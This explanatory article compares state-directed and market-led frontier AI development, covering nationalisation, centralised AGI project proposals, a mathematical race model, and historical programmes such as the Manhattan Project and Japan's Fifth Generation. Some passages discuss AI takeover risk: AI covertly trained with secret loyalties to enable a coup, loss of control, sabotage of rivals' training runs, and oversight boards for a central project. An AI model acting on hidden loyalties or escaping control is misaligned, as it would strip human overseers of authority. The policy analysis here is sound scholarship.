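# State Direction and Private Leadership in National AI Development

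## What state direction and private leadership mean

State direction and private leadership are two ways of organising a country's development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Under state direction, a government sets goals or limits for the work or allocates its resources, regardless of who owns the firms doing it. Under private leadership, or market-led development, firms decide what to build for customers and fund it with private money. Most governments with an AI programme mix the two.

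The dispute is mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI labs are the companies or institutes that train these models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) in the United States, and DeepSeek in China. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and it requires compute, meaning chips and data centres. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that training at the frontier takes many thousands of advanced chips. Few organisations can afford that many, and a government can fund, ration or monitor physical equipment in such quantities.

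A state can be strong in one part of this supply chain and nearly absent from another. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a Vanderbilt University study, divides the chain into four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models with their data, and applications. In late 2024, *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) counted eight of the ten most powerful supercomputers on the public Top500 list as government-owned or government-affiliated. The most capable language models at that time came from private firms.

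Public argument tends to reduce this to a choice between two systems. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". Adam Thierer takes the other side in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs, and that AI is only the latest case. Both positions are clear about what should happen, but they reveal little about what a particular government controls today, since a state can delay a lab's next product without owning any part of the lab.

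### Five questions to ask of any country

A more useful description comes from asking five things separately:

- Who owns the labs?
- Who pays for the work?
- Who sets the goals?
- Who buys the results?
- Who can stop a release?

The organisation that owns AI computing equipment is not always the one that pays for it. Sitaraman and Parek report that India's national AI programme obtained access to more than 18,000 AI chips from ten bidding companies. The companies keep the machines and rent them at a discount to users in the programme, for an initial thirty-six months. France has the reverse arrangement in the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. The French state owns it, and the American company Hugging Face was among those that used it to train an open language model called Bloom. A foundation can also be the main payer. Chavez reports that the Novo Nordisk Foundation provided 85 percent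 of the money for Denmark's Gefion supercomputer and the Danish government provided 15 percent.

The funder of an AI project does not always choose its goals. New York State finances Empire AI, a university computing project, but leaves the technical decisions largely to scientists at the partner universities. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China's AI industry as more focused on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines than on human-level general intelligence. It attributes this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to the labs' shortage of compute and capital, so what looks like compliance with a state plan may partly be a response to limited resources.

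A large customer can try to set terms for a company it doesn't own. Anthropic supplied its models to the US government but excluded their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to these exclusions in early 2026. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, treats the conflict as one over who draws the line between safe use and strategically necessary use.

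It is hardest to tell who holds the power to stop a release. *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake*, a CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs in July 2026, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT 5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners. US export controls had also held up Anthropic's models. According to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the Anthropic decision, and nobody had settled who had the authority to make it.

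The essay concludes from this that the main dispute is now over authority rather than ownership. That seems right for decisions about release, but ownership still matters for who gets the profits. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted giving the public a stake in AI companies, the stated aim was a share of the profits, which no release rule would provide.

### Nationalisation and what falls short of it

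Nationalisation means the state takes ownership of a firm or its assets. Soft nationalisation means the state gains control through contracts, rules, security demands or shareholdings without taking full ownership. The Cairo Review describes the soft kind as already under way in the United States and expects it to advance in stages. First, the government would gather information through model testing, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters. It would then attach conditions to some deployments or to the release of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Later, some development work would become classified, and the government would get priority access to chips and power. Outright seizure would become a serious option only if those measures proved inadequate, or in a crisis.

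The term "soft nationalisation" is so broad that it can cover both a duty to report test results and a government veto over a product, though these leave a firm in very different positions. The five questions help because answering them requires a writer to specify which power has moved and to whom.

"Centralised project" is a narrower term for one government-controlled effort that absorbs or replaces a country's leading labs. A state that nationalised three labs and left them competing would not have a centralised project. Licensing every large training run would not create one either, so long as several labs could obtain licences. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the case for a centralised project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. It concludes that the overall effect is very unclear,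 but leans tentatively against centralising because doing so would concentrate power.

Industrial policy is government action meant to build up chosen industries. Governments usually use it to strengthen domestic firms rather than control them, though a single measure can do both. For example, the US government's $8.9 billion purchase of 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel supports a domestic supplier and makes the government a shareholder. Chavez uses a related term, sovereign AI, for a policy of putting AI models, infrastructure and data in the hands of domestic actors. When governments build or buy AI for this purpose, they act as market participants rather than regulators.

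The distinction between inducing a firm and compelling it applies to all of these. A government induces a firm if refusing would mean forgoing a subsidy, a contract or cheap compute, and compels it if refusing would bring a penalty or a legal bar on its business.

Two American orders illustrate the difference between compulsion and inducement. In 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results. President Trump's order of June 2026 lets labs voluntarily give the government access to a model before release, within a 30-day window. This is formally an inducement, but The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believed officials expected early access whether or not any rule required it. A firm that depends on the same government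 for contracts, power and export permission may find it hard to refuse.

### Four models of public AI

Governments also build AI resources themselves or arrange for others to build them. Sitaraman and Parek call these efforts public AI and sort them into four models.

In outsourced provision, the government obtains resources from private firms. The United States does this in the pilot of its National AI Research Resource, where companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Anthropic donate computing time, tools and model access to researchers. This method is quick, but it can entrench firms that already dominate the market, and it leaves officials with less knowledge of their own.

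Canada represents networked collaboration, in which the state funds universities, research institutes and non-profits and largely lets them set their own direction. This model can support work with no obvious route to profit, but a network needs great scale and coordination to compete with private labs for talent.

State-corporate fusion describes countries where the state has a major presence in business through investment funds and state-owned companies. China is the main example. Its government can act quickly and keep developers' interests close to its own, but outsiders find it hard to tell public benefit from private gain.

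A public option is a service that the government funds and runs alongside private ones. One example is Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, a computing system open to public researchers and commercial users. It widens access and adds a competitor, but it needs sustained public spending and enough skilled staff, and it is small compared with private systems.

These models describe programmes more than countries. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, appears under state-corporate fusion because members of its royal families both invest in AI and head government agencies, and under public options because its Falcon models are publicly owned. Sitaraman has written in favour of public options for years. The advantages and drawbacks in the paper are based mostly on reasoning rather than measured results.

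There are two larger limits. First, Sitaraman and Parek deliberately leave out regulation, so their scheme helps identify who owns, pays for and builds a system but hardly helps identify who can stop its release. Second, several programmes in this field are far from the frontier. Singapore launched its SEA-LION family of language models in 2023 with about $52 million, which was enough to build useful models for Southeast Asian languages but not to rival the leading American systems.

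### Where things stood in December 2026

The strongest AI labs are private American firms, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. "Private" here means not owned by the state, so it includes companies with public shareholders. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company was valued at $1.5 trillion when trading began, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026).

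China's leading labs are largely private too. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. In that first round, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share, and the top outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*).

DeepSeek received little state money until its second funding round, in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* named the investors, some of them powerful state-backed institutions. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, relaying that report in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), put the state investors' share at about 27 percent, up from 2 percent in the first round.

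The 27 percent is state investors' share of the money in the second round, not their holding in the company. Registration records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) show that the joint vehicle for all the second-round investors holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. If state investors received shares in proportion to their money, they bought a little under 5 percent of the lab in that round. A stake that size gives little control by itself, but Beijing has other instruments, such as model registration and the allocation of compute, so it needs shares less than a government without them would.

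The July report on OpenAI described early talks with Washington about giving the government 5 percent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. A deal of that size would probably need an act of Congress. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* cautions that such moves in the two countries look alike but rest on different strategies.

The American position shifted between May 2025 and the summer of 2026. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher described the existing order as "Light-Touch", with private development and limited government intervention, and predicted that governments would become more involved as AI gained strategic importance. By the summer of 2026, "market-led" still accurately described who owned the American labs and who provided most of their funding, but it described poorly who could stop a release.

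### Why no experiment settles the matter

Nobody can run a controlled experiment to find out whether state direction or market leadership works better, and very few countries have frontier labs to compare. The United States and China differ in capital, law and access to chips as well as in the role of the state. Each country's policies also affect the other's labs. For example, American export controls reduce the compute available to Chinese labs, so a Chinese lab's results partly reflect American policy.

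Success can attract state money as well as result from it. DeepSeek was already famous when the large state investors bought in. Anyone who later finds that state-backed Chinese labs perform well will have to ask how much of that performance came from the backing and how much from investors choosing labs that were already strong.

The remaining evidence is of three kinds, each partial. Researchers can reason about how a merger of labs might change safety, speed or the concentration of power, but Forethought's uncertain verdict suggests that such reasoning is limited without facts about the particular project. Completed state-directed technology projects have known costs and outcomes, but their industries may resemble AI only loosely. Statistical studies come closest to an experiment. By comparing hundreds or thousands of firms, researchers can sometimes isolate the effect of a subsidy, though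 the firms are seldom anything like a frontier lab.

Studies of single countries show how ownership, money and orders fit together in practice, but rarely show which of them produced the result. The best evidence on compulsion is legal. Statutes set out what a government may demand of a firm, and courts test those powers in actual disputes, though their rulings are often provisional and made on narrow grounds. Only the record of contracts, negotiations and refusals shows whether a government will use a power and whether a firm will comply before the government invokes it. That record is incomplete because many dealings are classified or commercially secret, and much of what becomes public comes from people with a stake in the outcome.

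## Theoretical arguments for one central project and for several private ones

Proposals for a centralised project differ in how much they would merge. The best-known official proposal is in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. All 12 commissioners approved the report, which recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI-related goods a DX rating, the highest priority in the system that tells suppliers which orders to fill first.

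Despite the name, this plan would leave the labs separate. In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said the plan "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. This is industrial policy on a very large scale, and it would become a centralised project only if the government gave all the work to one team.

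Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes about superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans, in *IV. The Project*, part of the 2024 series Situational Awareness. He expects the leading American labs to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies. Staff would not have to become government employees, and the government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing.

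Aschenbrenner's main claim is a forecast that some such project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. The labs were still separate companies in December 2026, which neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. Forethought doubts that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two. A government worried about security can also get involved through contracts.

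### The case for merging

The security argument starts from theft, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't withstand a full Chinese espionage effort. Adequate defence would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure facilities and physical protection of the data centres.

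Some independent evidence supports the claim that the labs' security is weak. The research organisation RAND grades lab security on five levels. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company then met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders but not a leading state.

That is a good reason for governments to help with security, but they could help several labs at once. Forethought suggests the US government could supply strong protection to each lab or require it by law. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend, and a thief could no longer pick the weakest of several labs. But it would attract earlier and more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it would have more people and buildings to protect than the separate labs had. Forethought thinks merging is more likely to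 keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which would have a stronger motive to steal them.

Aschenbrenner also argues that the government, not a private company, should command superintelligence. A chief executive who controlled it could overthrow the government, and wouldn't need the lab's employees to cooperate because AI would have replaced most of them. Governments have courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at their first test. But automation also weakens the case for government control, because a president whose AI systems had replaced soldiers and officials would have less need of obedient generals.

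The remaining arguments for a central project concern speed. Labs that fear being overtaken have a reason to skimp on safety, and a single American project would have no domestic rival. It might also get further ahead of China by pooling chips and researchers, then use some of that lead to slow down when AI became dangerous.

Forethought gives several reasons why this could fail. A merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own labs in response, or blockade Taiwan, which makes many of the world's chips. A government that had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically hard to pause. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said the American government, rather than the Chinese, should have the capability. His answer doesn't address whether the government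 that had AGI could control it.

Governments can also try to reduce racing between domestic labs without merging them. Forethought proposes regulation and notes that teams inside a single project might still race each other. Competition can improve safety if labs scrutinise rivals' models or publish safety research to look more responsible.

In September 2026, American labs tried to slow AI development without merging. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI joined Anthropic's pledge to do so and paused training of its most capable models, and leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. These measures were voluntary, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month. The episode shows that competitors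 can promise to slow down together, but it is weaker evidence that they would keep the promise once one of them fell behind.

### The case against merging

Forethought leans against a single project mainly out of concern about concentration of power. Competing labs employ people who could recognise a rival's misconduct and who have a commercial reason to expose it. They also have to sell good models cheaply, which spreads the power of AI to their customers. A merged project would face neither pressure. It would probably also be closer to the government than any one of several labs, which would have to share access to one president.

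Forethought's most extreme concern is a coup, for example through secret loyalties, where someone covertly trains an AI system to serve a particular person or group. With a single project, fewer independent experts could detect this. A carefully designed project might publish its risk analyses, limit its political spending and let many companies sell its models. But officials could later abandon these policies, whereas competing labs have to keep selling their models to survive.

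This argument is weaker if power would concentrate anyway. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government if AI then improves quickly enough. That project could belong to a company as well as a state. Several labs would then check one another only until one of them pulled far enough ahead.

A merger might also provoke other countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, using methods that could range from covert cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe it already describes relations between the AI powers. As a precedent for considering such sabotage, they cite American discussions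 in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme.

Their argument is against bids for dominance, so it applies to a merger only if the merger looks like such a bid. A joint project with data centres open to foreign inspection might alarm Beijing less than a private lab racing to superintelligence with Pentagon support. Their warning applies more clearly to the commission's 2024 proposal, because racing was its stated purpose.

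Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with the security argument. Barnett and Scher point out that it requires labs secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, yet insecure enough for rival states to see their progress and interfere. The sealed project Aschenbrenner wants would hide that progress from rivals. A rival that expected to lose its chance to interfere might strike early.

Barnett and Scher rate four dangers under several possible futures. They rate the risk of misuse by malicious actors as low under a US national project and high under light-touch private development. They rate the risks of war and of lock-in (the world becoming stuck in a harmful state such as a permanent dictatorship) as high under the national project and medium under private development. They rate the risk of loss of control as high under both. These ratings are judgements, and they don't isolate the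 effect of merging projects, because Barnett and Scher define their national project as a race for global dominance. They prefer an internationally coordinated halt to either approach.

### Public ownership from the left

On the left, the argument is mainly about private power at home. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, treats control of AI as a question of sovereignty. A few owners control a technology that they expect to eliminate large numbers of white-collar jobs and that some of their own researchers fear could kill everyone. People outside the labs cannot tell whether these warnings are sincere or meant to raise the companies' value. Ackerman therefore wants the public to take the companies without compensating their owners, whereas France paid heavily for its nationalisations in the 1980s.

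Senator Bernie Sanders has made a milder proposal, that the government own half of each large AI company. Neither proposal requires a centralised project. Labs could still compete, though they would all answer to the same owner.

Ackerman also objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the "Security State". Public ownership would not automatically solve that problem, because if the shares went to the executive branch, the branch that runs the intelligence agencies would also own the labs. Ackerman's aim of popular control would need an owner with some independence from those agencies, and rules about what that owner could order a lab to build.

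### The economics of planning and competition

Economists had similar disputes long before AI. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that no planner could collect it. Prices let people act on what they know without reporting it to anyone. Hayek later described competition as a way to discover things nobody knew.

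Thierer's R Street Institute essay applies the same idea to AI. If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, whereas in a competitive market no one has to make those choices for everybody. Thierer extends this to every form of state ownership, including equity stakes and profit-sharing. The argument is strongest against a single project, which would put one management in charge of every large research bet, and much weaker against a 5 percent shareholding, which would leave the labs' managers free to make different bets.

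Hayek's argument is also weaker where the main task is to build more of something engineers already understand. Each private lab plans its own research centrally, and competition helps by trying several such plans and letting the bad ones fail. This helps most when nobody knows which method will work. A central project also depends on researchers being willing to stay. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised Chinese lab could fall behind despite privileged access to state compute if it lost its best engineers or became slower to try new things.

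The Hungarian economist János Kornai explained why failing plans may survive under state ownership. He observed that socialist enterprises often expected the state to cover their losses, and called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expect a rescue have less reason to control costs or drop a failing project. A national AGI project would probably have this problem, since no government would want to close it while a rival's project continued. But a private lab can also have a soft budget constraint if investors believe the US government considers it too important to fail.

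The main economic argument for state action is that markets do not price harm to outsiders. Suppose a lab could spend $1 billion to remove a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the public $1 trillion. On average, the precaution would save the public $10 billion. But if the lab itself could lose no more than $50 billion, the precaution would save it only $500 million on average, so a lab that considered only its own money would not pay for it.

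The government can close this gap without owning or merging labs, for instance by making them liable for more of the damage they cause. Thierer favours broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations. Aschenbrenner replies that regulation would be too slow once AI began to accelerate AI research, because officials would face new and ambiguous dangers every week. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will advance. A state project would also expose people in other countries to risks they had no vote on.

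### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the racing argument as a small mathematical model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

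A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. If the trailing team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes its expected payoff about *s* − Δ. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader picks the highest safety level that satisfies this condition:

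*s* = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The trailing team then expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it waits or overtakes. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the trailing team would expect 0.25 from waiting and almost 0.3 from overtaking, so it would overtake. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can choose full safety without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

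The model also gives averages over many races, with capabilities drawn at random. If capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, enmity is 0.5 and information is public, the model's average chance of disaster is about 42 percent for two teams, 53 percent for three and 67 percent for five. The chance rises because the two most capable teams tend to be closer together when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, to reduce their number and lower enmity.

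The result depends heavily on how capable a merged team would be, which they do not specify. For example, if two American labs had capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and a Chinese lab had 0.5 (invented numbers), a merger could help or fail.

| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| American labs merge and stay at 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
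| They merge, and pooled chips raise them to 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| They merge, and bureaucracy lowers them to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| They merge at 0.9, and China merges its labs and reaches 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| They merge at 0.9, and enmity doubles | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

A merger helps here because it removes the leader's closest competitor. The benefit disappears if the merged lab becomes much less capable or the foreign rival catches up, and it shrinks if the rival grows more hostile. Theory alone cannot establish which of these conditions would hold in the United States or China. That would take evidence about how real merged projects perform and how rivals respond.

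Surprisingly, more information can make the race in the model more dangerous. With two teams and the same settings as before, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 42 percent if both know everything. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. If this applies to real labs, publishing test results could increase the danger by revealing who is ahead. Merging teams is not always safer. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, additional teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking large risks.

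Armstrong and colleagues call the model simplified and list refinements, such as uncertain capabilities and levels of enmity that vary between pairs of teams. Some of its other omissions matter more for centralisation. In the model, full safety precautions always prevent disaster, so a team with no rivals would face no risk. In reality, a monopoly could still fail because nobody knew how to control the system. The model also leaves out regulators, spies, saboteurs and customers who prefer safer products.

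The model also omits concentration of power. If the winner's AI works as intended, the outcome counts as a success, even if the winner then uses the AI to rule everyone else. The model represents the other teams' disappointment as enmity but includes no payoff for the public. So it can support the claim that fewer racers are safer, but it cannot test the main argument against having only one.

### Designs between one project and many

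Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Members would jointly carry out frontier training runs at heavily secured facilities, and would join partly to get access to advanced chips. Belfield expects it to be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than a project run by large technology companies or by one country. The partnership would begin with a pilot and expand according to the results. Later it would absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries.

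The pilot is attractive because governments could learn how a joint lab performs before committing to it. Allies could also restrain an American president in ways that domestic agencies might not, which is partly why Aschenbrenner also wants a coalition of democracies. But once the partnership had absorbed the other projects, it would be a centralised project run by several governments. It might still hold too much power, though the risk would be smaller if each government could block the others.

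Belfield's plan depends on frontier training still needing enormous amounts of compute. He estimated in 2024 that a training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people, after cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought no start-up could raise that much. Anthropic's record share sale in November 2026 suggests that private investors can supply more money than he expected, which weakens the claim that cost alone will force labs into a joint project. Belfield also allowed years or decades for building such institutions, which may be too slow if AI keeps advancing at its recent pace.

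Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then give several private companies access to models close to the best to adapt and sell. Alternatively, separate labs could continue but need a central body's approval before trying to train a significantly more capable model. To stop one lab from getting too far ahead of its competitors, the government could require the leader to sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

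*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether to centralise. It draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and describes how a US government project could limit the danger if one existed. The main safeguard is a board of technical experts, to which Congress would give legal power to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Development could resume after each checkpoint only if the project made a positive case that the next stage was safe.

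Technical teams would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous and have a representative argue their case to the board. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American intelligence alert system that began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

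These measures would replace some of the outside scrutiny that a merger removes, but it is harder to say whether they would remain effective. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become very powerful, and the same question applies to a board created by statute. Congress would at least have to know that the project existed, as it did not with the original Manhattan Project. Even Aschenbrenner, who argues urgently for merging, suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

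## Historical cases of state-directed technology

Supporters of a new Manhattan Project for AI assume that a government can speed up a technology's development by concentrating money and talent on it. Five well-known American programmes and one Japanese programme give some idea of when that works. The costs below are not adjusted for inflation.

| Programme | Goal | Cost | Who did the work | Who held the rights | Result |
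|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | An atomic bomb | $2.2 billion | Companies and universities under the Army | US government | Bomb tested and used in 1945 |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | Land people on the Moon and return them | $25.8 billion | Mostly contractors, managed by NASA | US government, unless NASA waived its rights | Six landings |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | A computer that reasons by logic | ¥54 billion | Researchers on loan from eight companies | A central institute (software copyright) | Working prototypes, little commercial use |
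| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Machines that see, understand speech and reason | About $1 billion | Universities and companies | Generally the contractors | Better parallel computers, no general machine intelligence |
| SEMATECH, 1987–96 | Restore American chip manufacturing | About $100 million a year from the government, matched by members | Chip companies jointly | The consortium | Industry recovered, for disputed reasons |
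| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21 | 300 million vaccine doses, the first by January 2021 | About $18 billion by October 2020 | Drug companies | Drug companies | First vaccines authorised in December 2020 |

### The Manhattan Project

The US Army began the Manhattan Project in 1942, after scientists had warned that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In early 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department nearly unlimited funding for the project, although they knew almost nothing about the work. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for the project, but the work continued and the first test took place in July.

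Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the $1.89 billion spent on the project by the end of 1945. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, accounted for 4 percent. Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium, accounted for 84 percent. Most of the project was therefore factory building, and the Army needed private industry for this.

The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a history from the US Energy Department, the company hesitated because the process went far beyond its experience. After a week-long review, its engineers thought regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told the company that the outcome of the war might depend on its answer. According to the Nuclear Museum, DuPont's president agreed only after a call from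 President Roosevelt.

DuPont agreed to take on the plutonium work in December 1942 on unusual terms. The government would pay all the company's costs plus a fee of one dollar, cover any losses and own any patents. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders did not want to look like profiteers again. But they insisted on complete control of the work, and the scientists who had been developing the process took a subordinate role. The Army set the goal, paid the bills and took the product, while DuPont managed the engineering.

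DuPont also remained free to leave. It asked Groves to find a replacement in September 1945 and, despite a plea from the Secretary of War, refused to stay beyond October 1946. When the government wanted new reactors for its hydrogen bomb programme in 1950, DuPont again demanded full responsibility, and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required the plant. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that the company again took one dollar and gave up the patents.

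The US government treated atomic patents as a means of control. Historian Alex Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* (2008) describes how the government secretly tried to acquire a monopoly on the patent rights for nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. The physicist Leo Szilard signed over his own rights after General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, told him to do so or leave the project. According to Wellerstein's *Atomic Patents*, the government wanted the patents partly to stop scientists and contractors from using ownership of an invention to influence atomic policy.

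### Apollo

Apollo had an even simpler goal. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts total spending at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. NASA's own figure is $19.4 billion. The difference probably comes mainly from the $5.2 billion that The Planetary Society includes for facilities, salaries and overhead.

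Contractors built most of NASA's equipment. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that 80 to 90 percent of the agency's budget in the 1960s went to outside contracts. Contractors had 376,700 people working on NASA's programmes in 1965, while the agency itself had 36,000 civil servants by 1966. The Saturn rockets alone involved more than 250 subcontractors, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*. NASA's leaders used contractors partly because skilled people already worked in the aerospace industry and the universities, and hiring them all into government would have taken too long.

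The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* made inventions from contractors' work for NASA the exclusive property of the United States unless the agency's head waived the government's rights. Even after a waiver, the government kept a free licence to use the invention.

US government spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, and the programme landed astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972. It ended when the government had achieved its goal and stopped funding it, since there were no other customers for Moon landings.

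### Two government attempts at machine intelligence

Japan's Fifth Generation project is a closer comparison than the atomic bomb or the Moon landing because it was an attempt to build AI. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started it in 1982 with a ten-year plan. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) describes a planned computer that would use about a thousand processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored facts, whereas ordinary computers of the time carried out instructions one after another. People would be able to talk to it in ordinary language and program it without special training.

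MITI had expected companies to share the cost of the Fifth Generation project, but they declined. Eight firms sent researchers to a new central institute, ICOT, at the government's expense. The work had no obvious commercial use, and because most of it took place in shared laboratories, no firm could easily use it to its own advantage. The final budget was about half what MITI had proposed. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the final cost as 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million.

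Parts of the engineering worked well. Uchida (1994) reports in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that ICOT built machines with about 1,000 processors, and that some programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors. One program later proved open results in algebra. But a MITI committee found the technology too far from the market's needs for companies to commercialise within a few years.

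One practical obstacle was that the main software ran only on ICOT's own machines, just as general-purpose parallel computers were coming onto the market. A two-year follow-on project rewrote the software for standard computers. ICOT held the copyright, rather than the government, and gave the software away for free.

An outside assessment, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, blamed the planning, arguing that nobody can fix ten years of basic research in advance, with set phases, milestones and hardware. ICOT had committed itself to logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws inferences from them. Cusumano notes that the project did not directly pursue neural networks, although Japanese companies were studying them in their own laboratories. Few people in 1982 could have predicted that today's leading AI models would be neural networks, which is a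 good reason not to base a whole national programme on one method.

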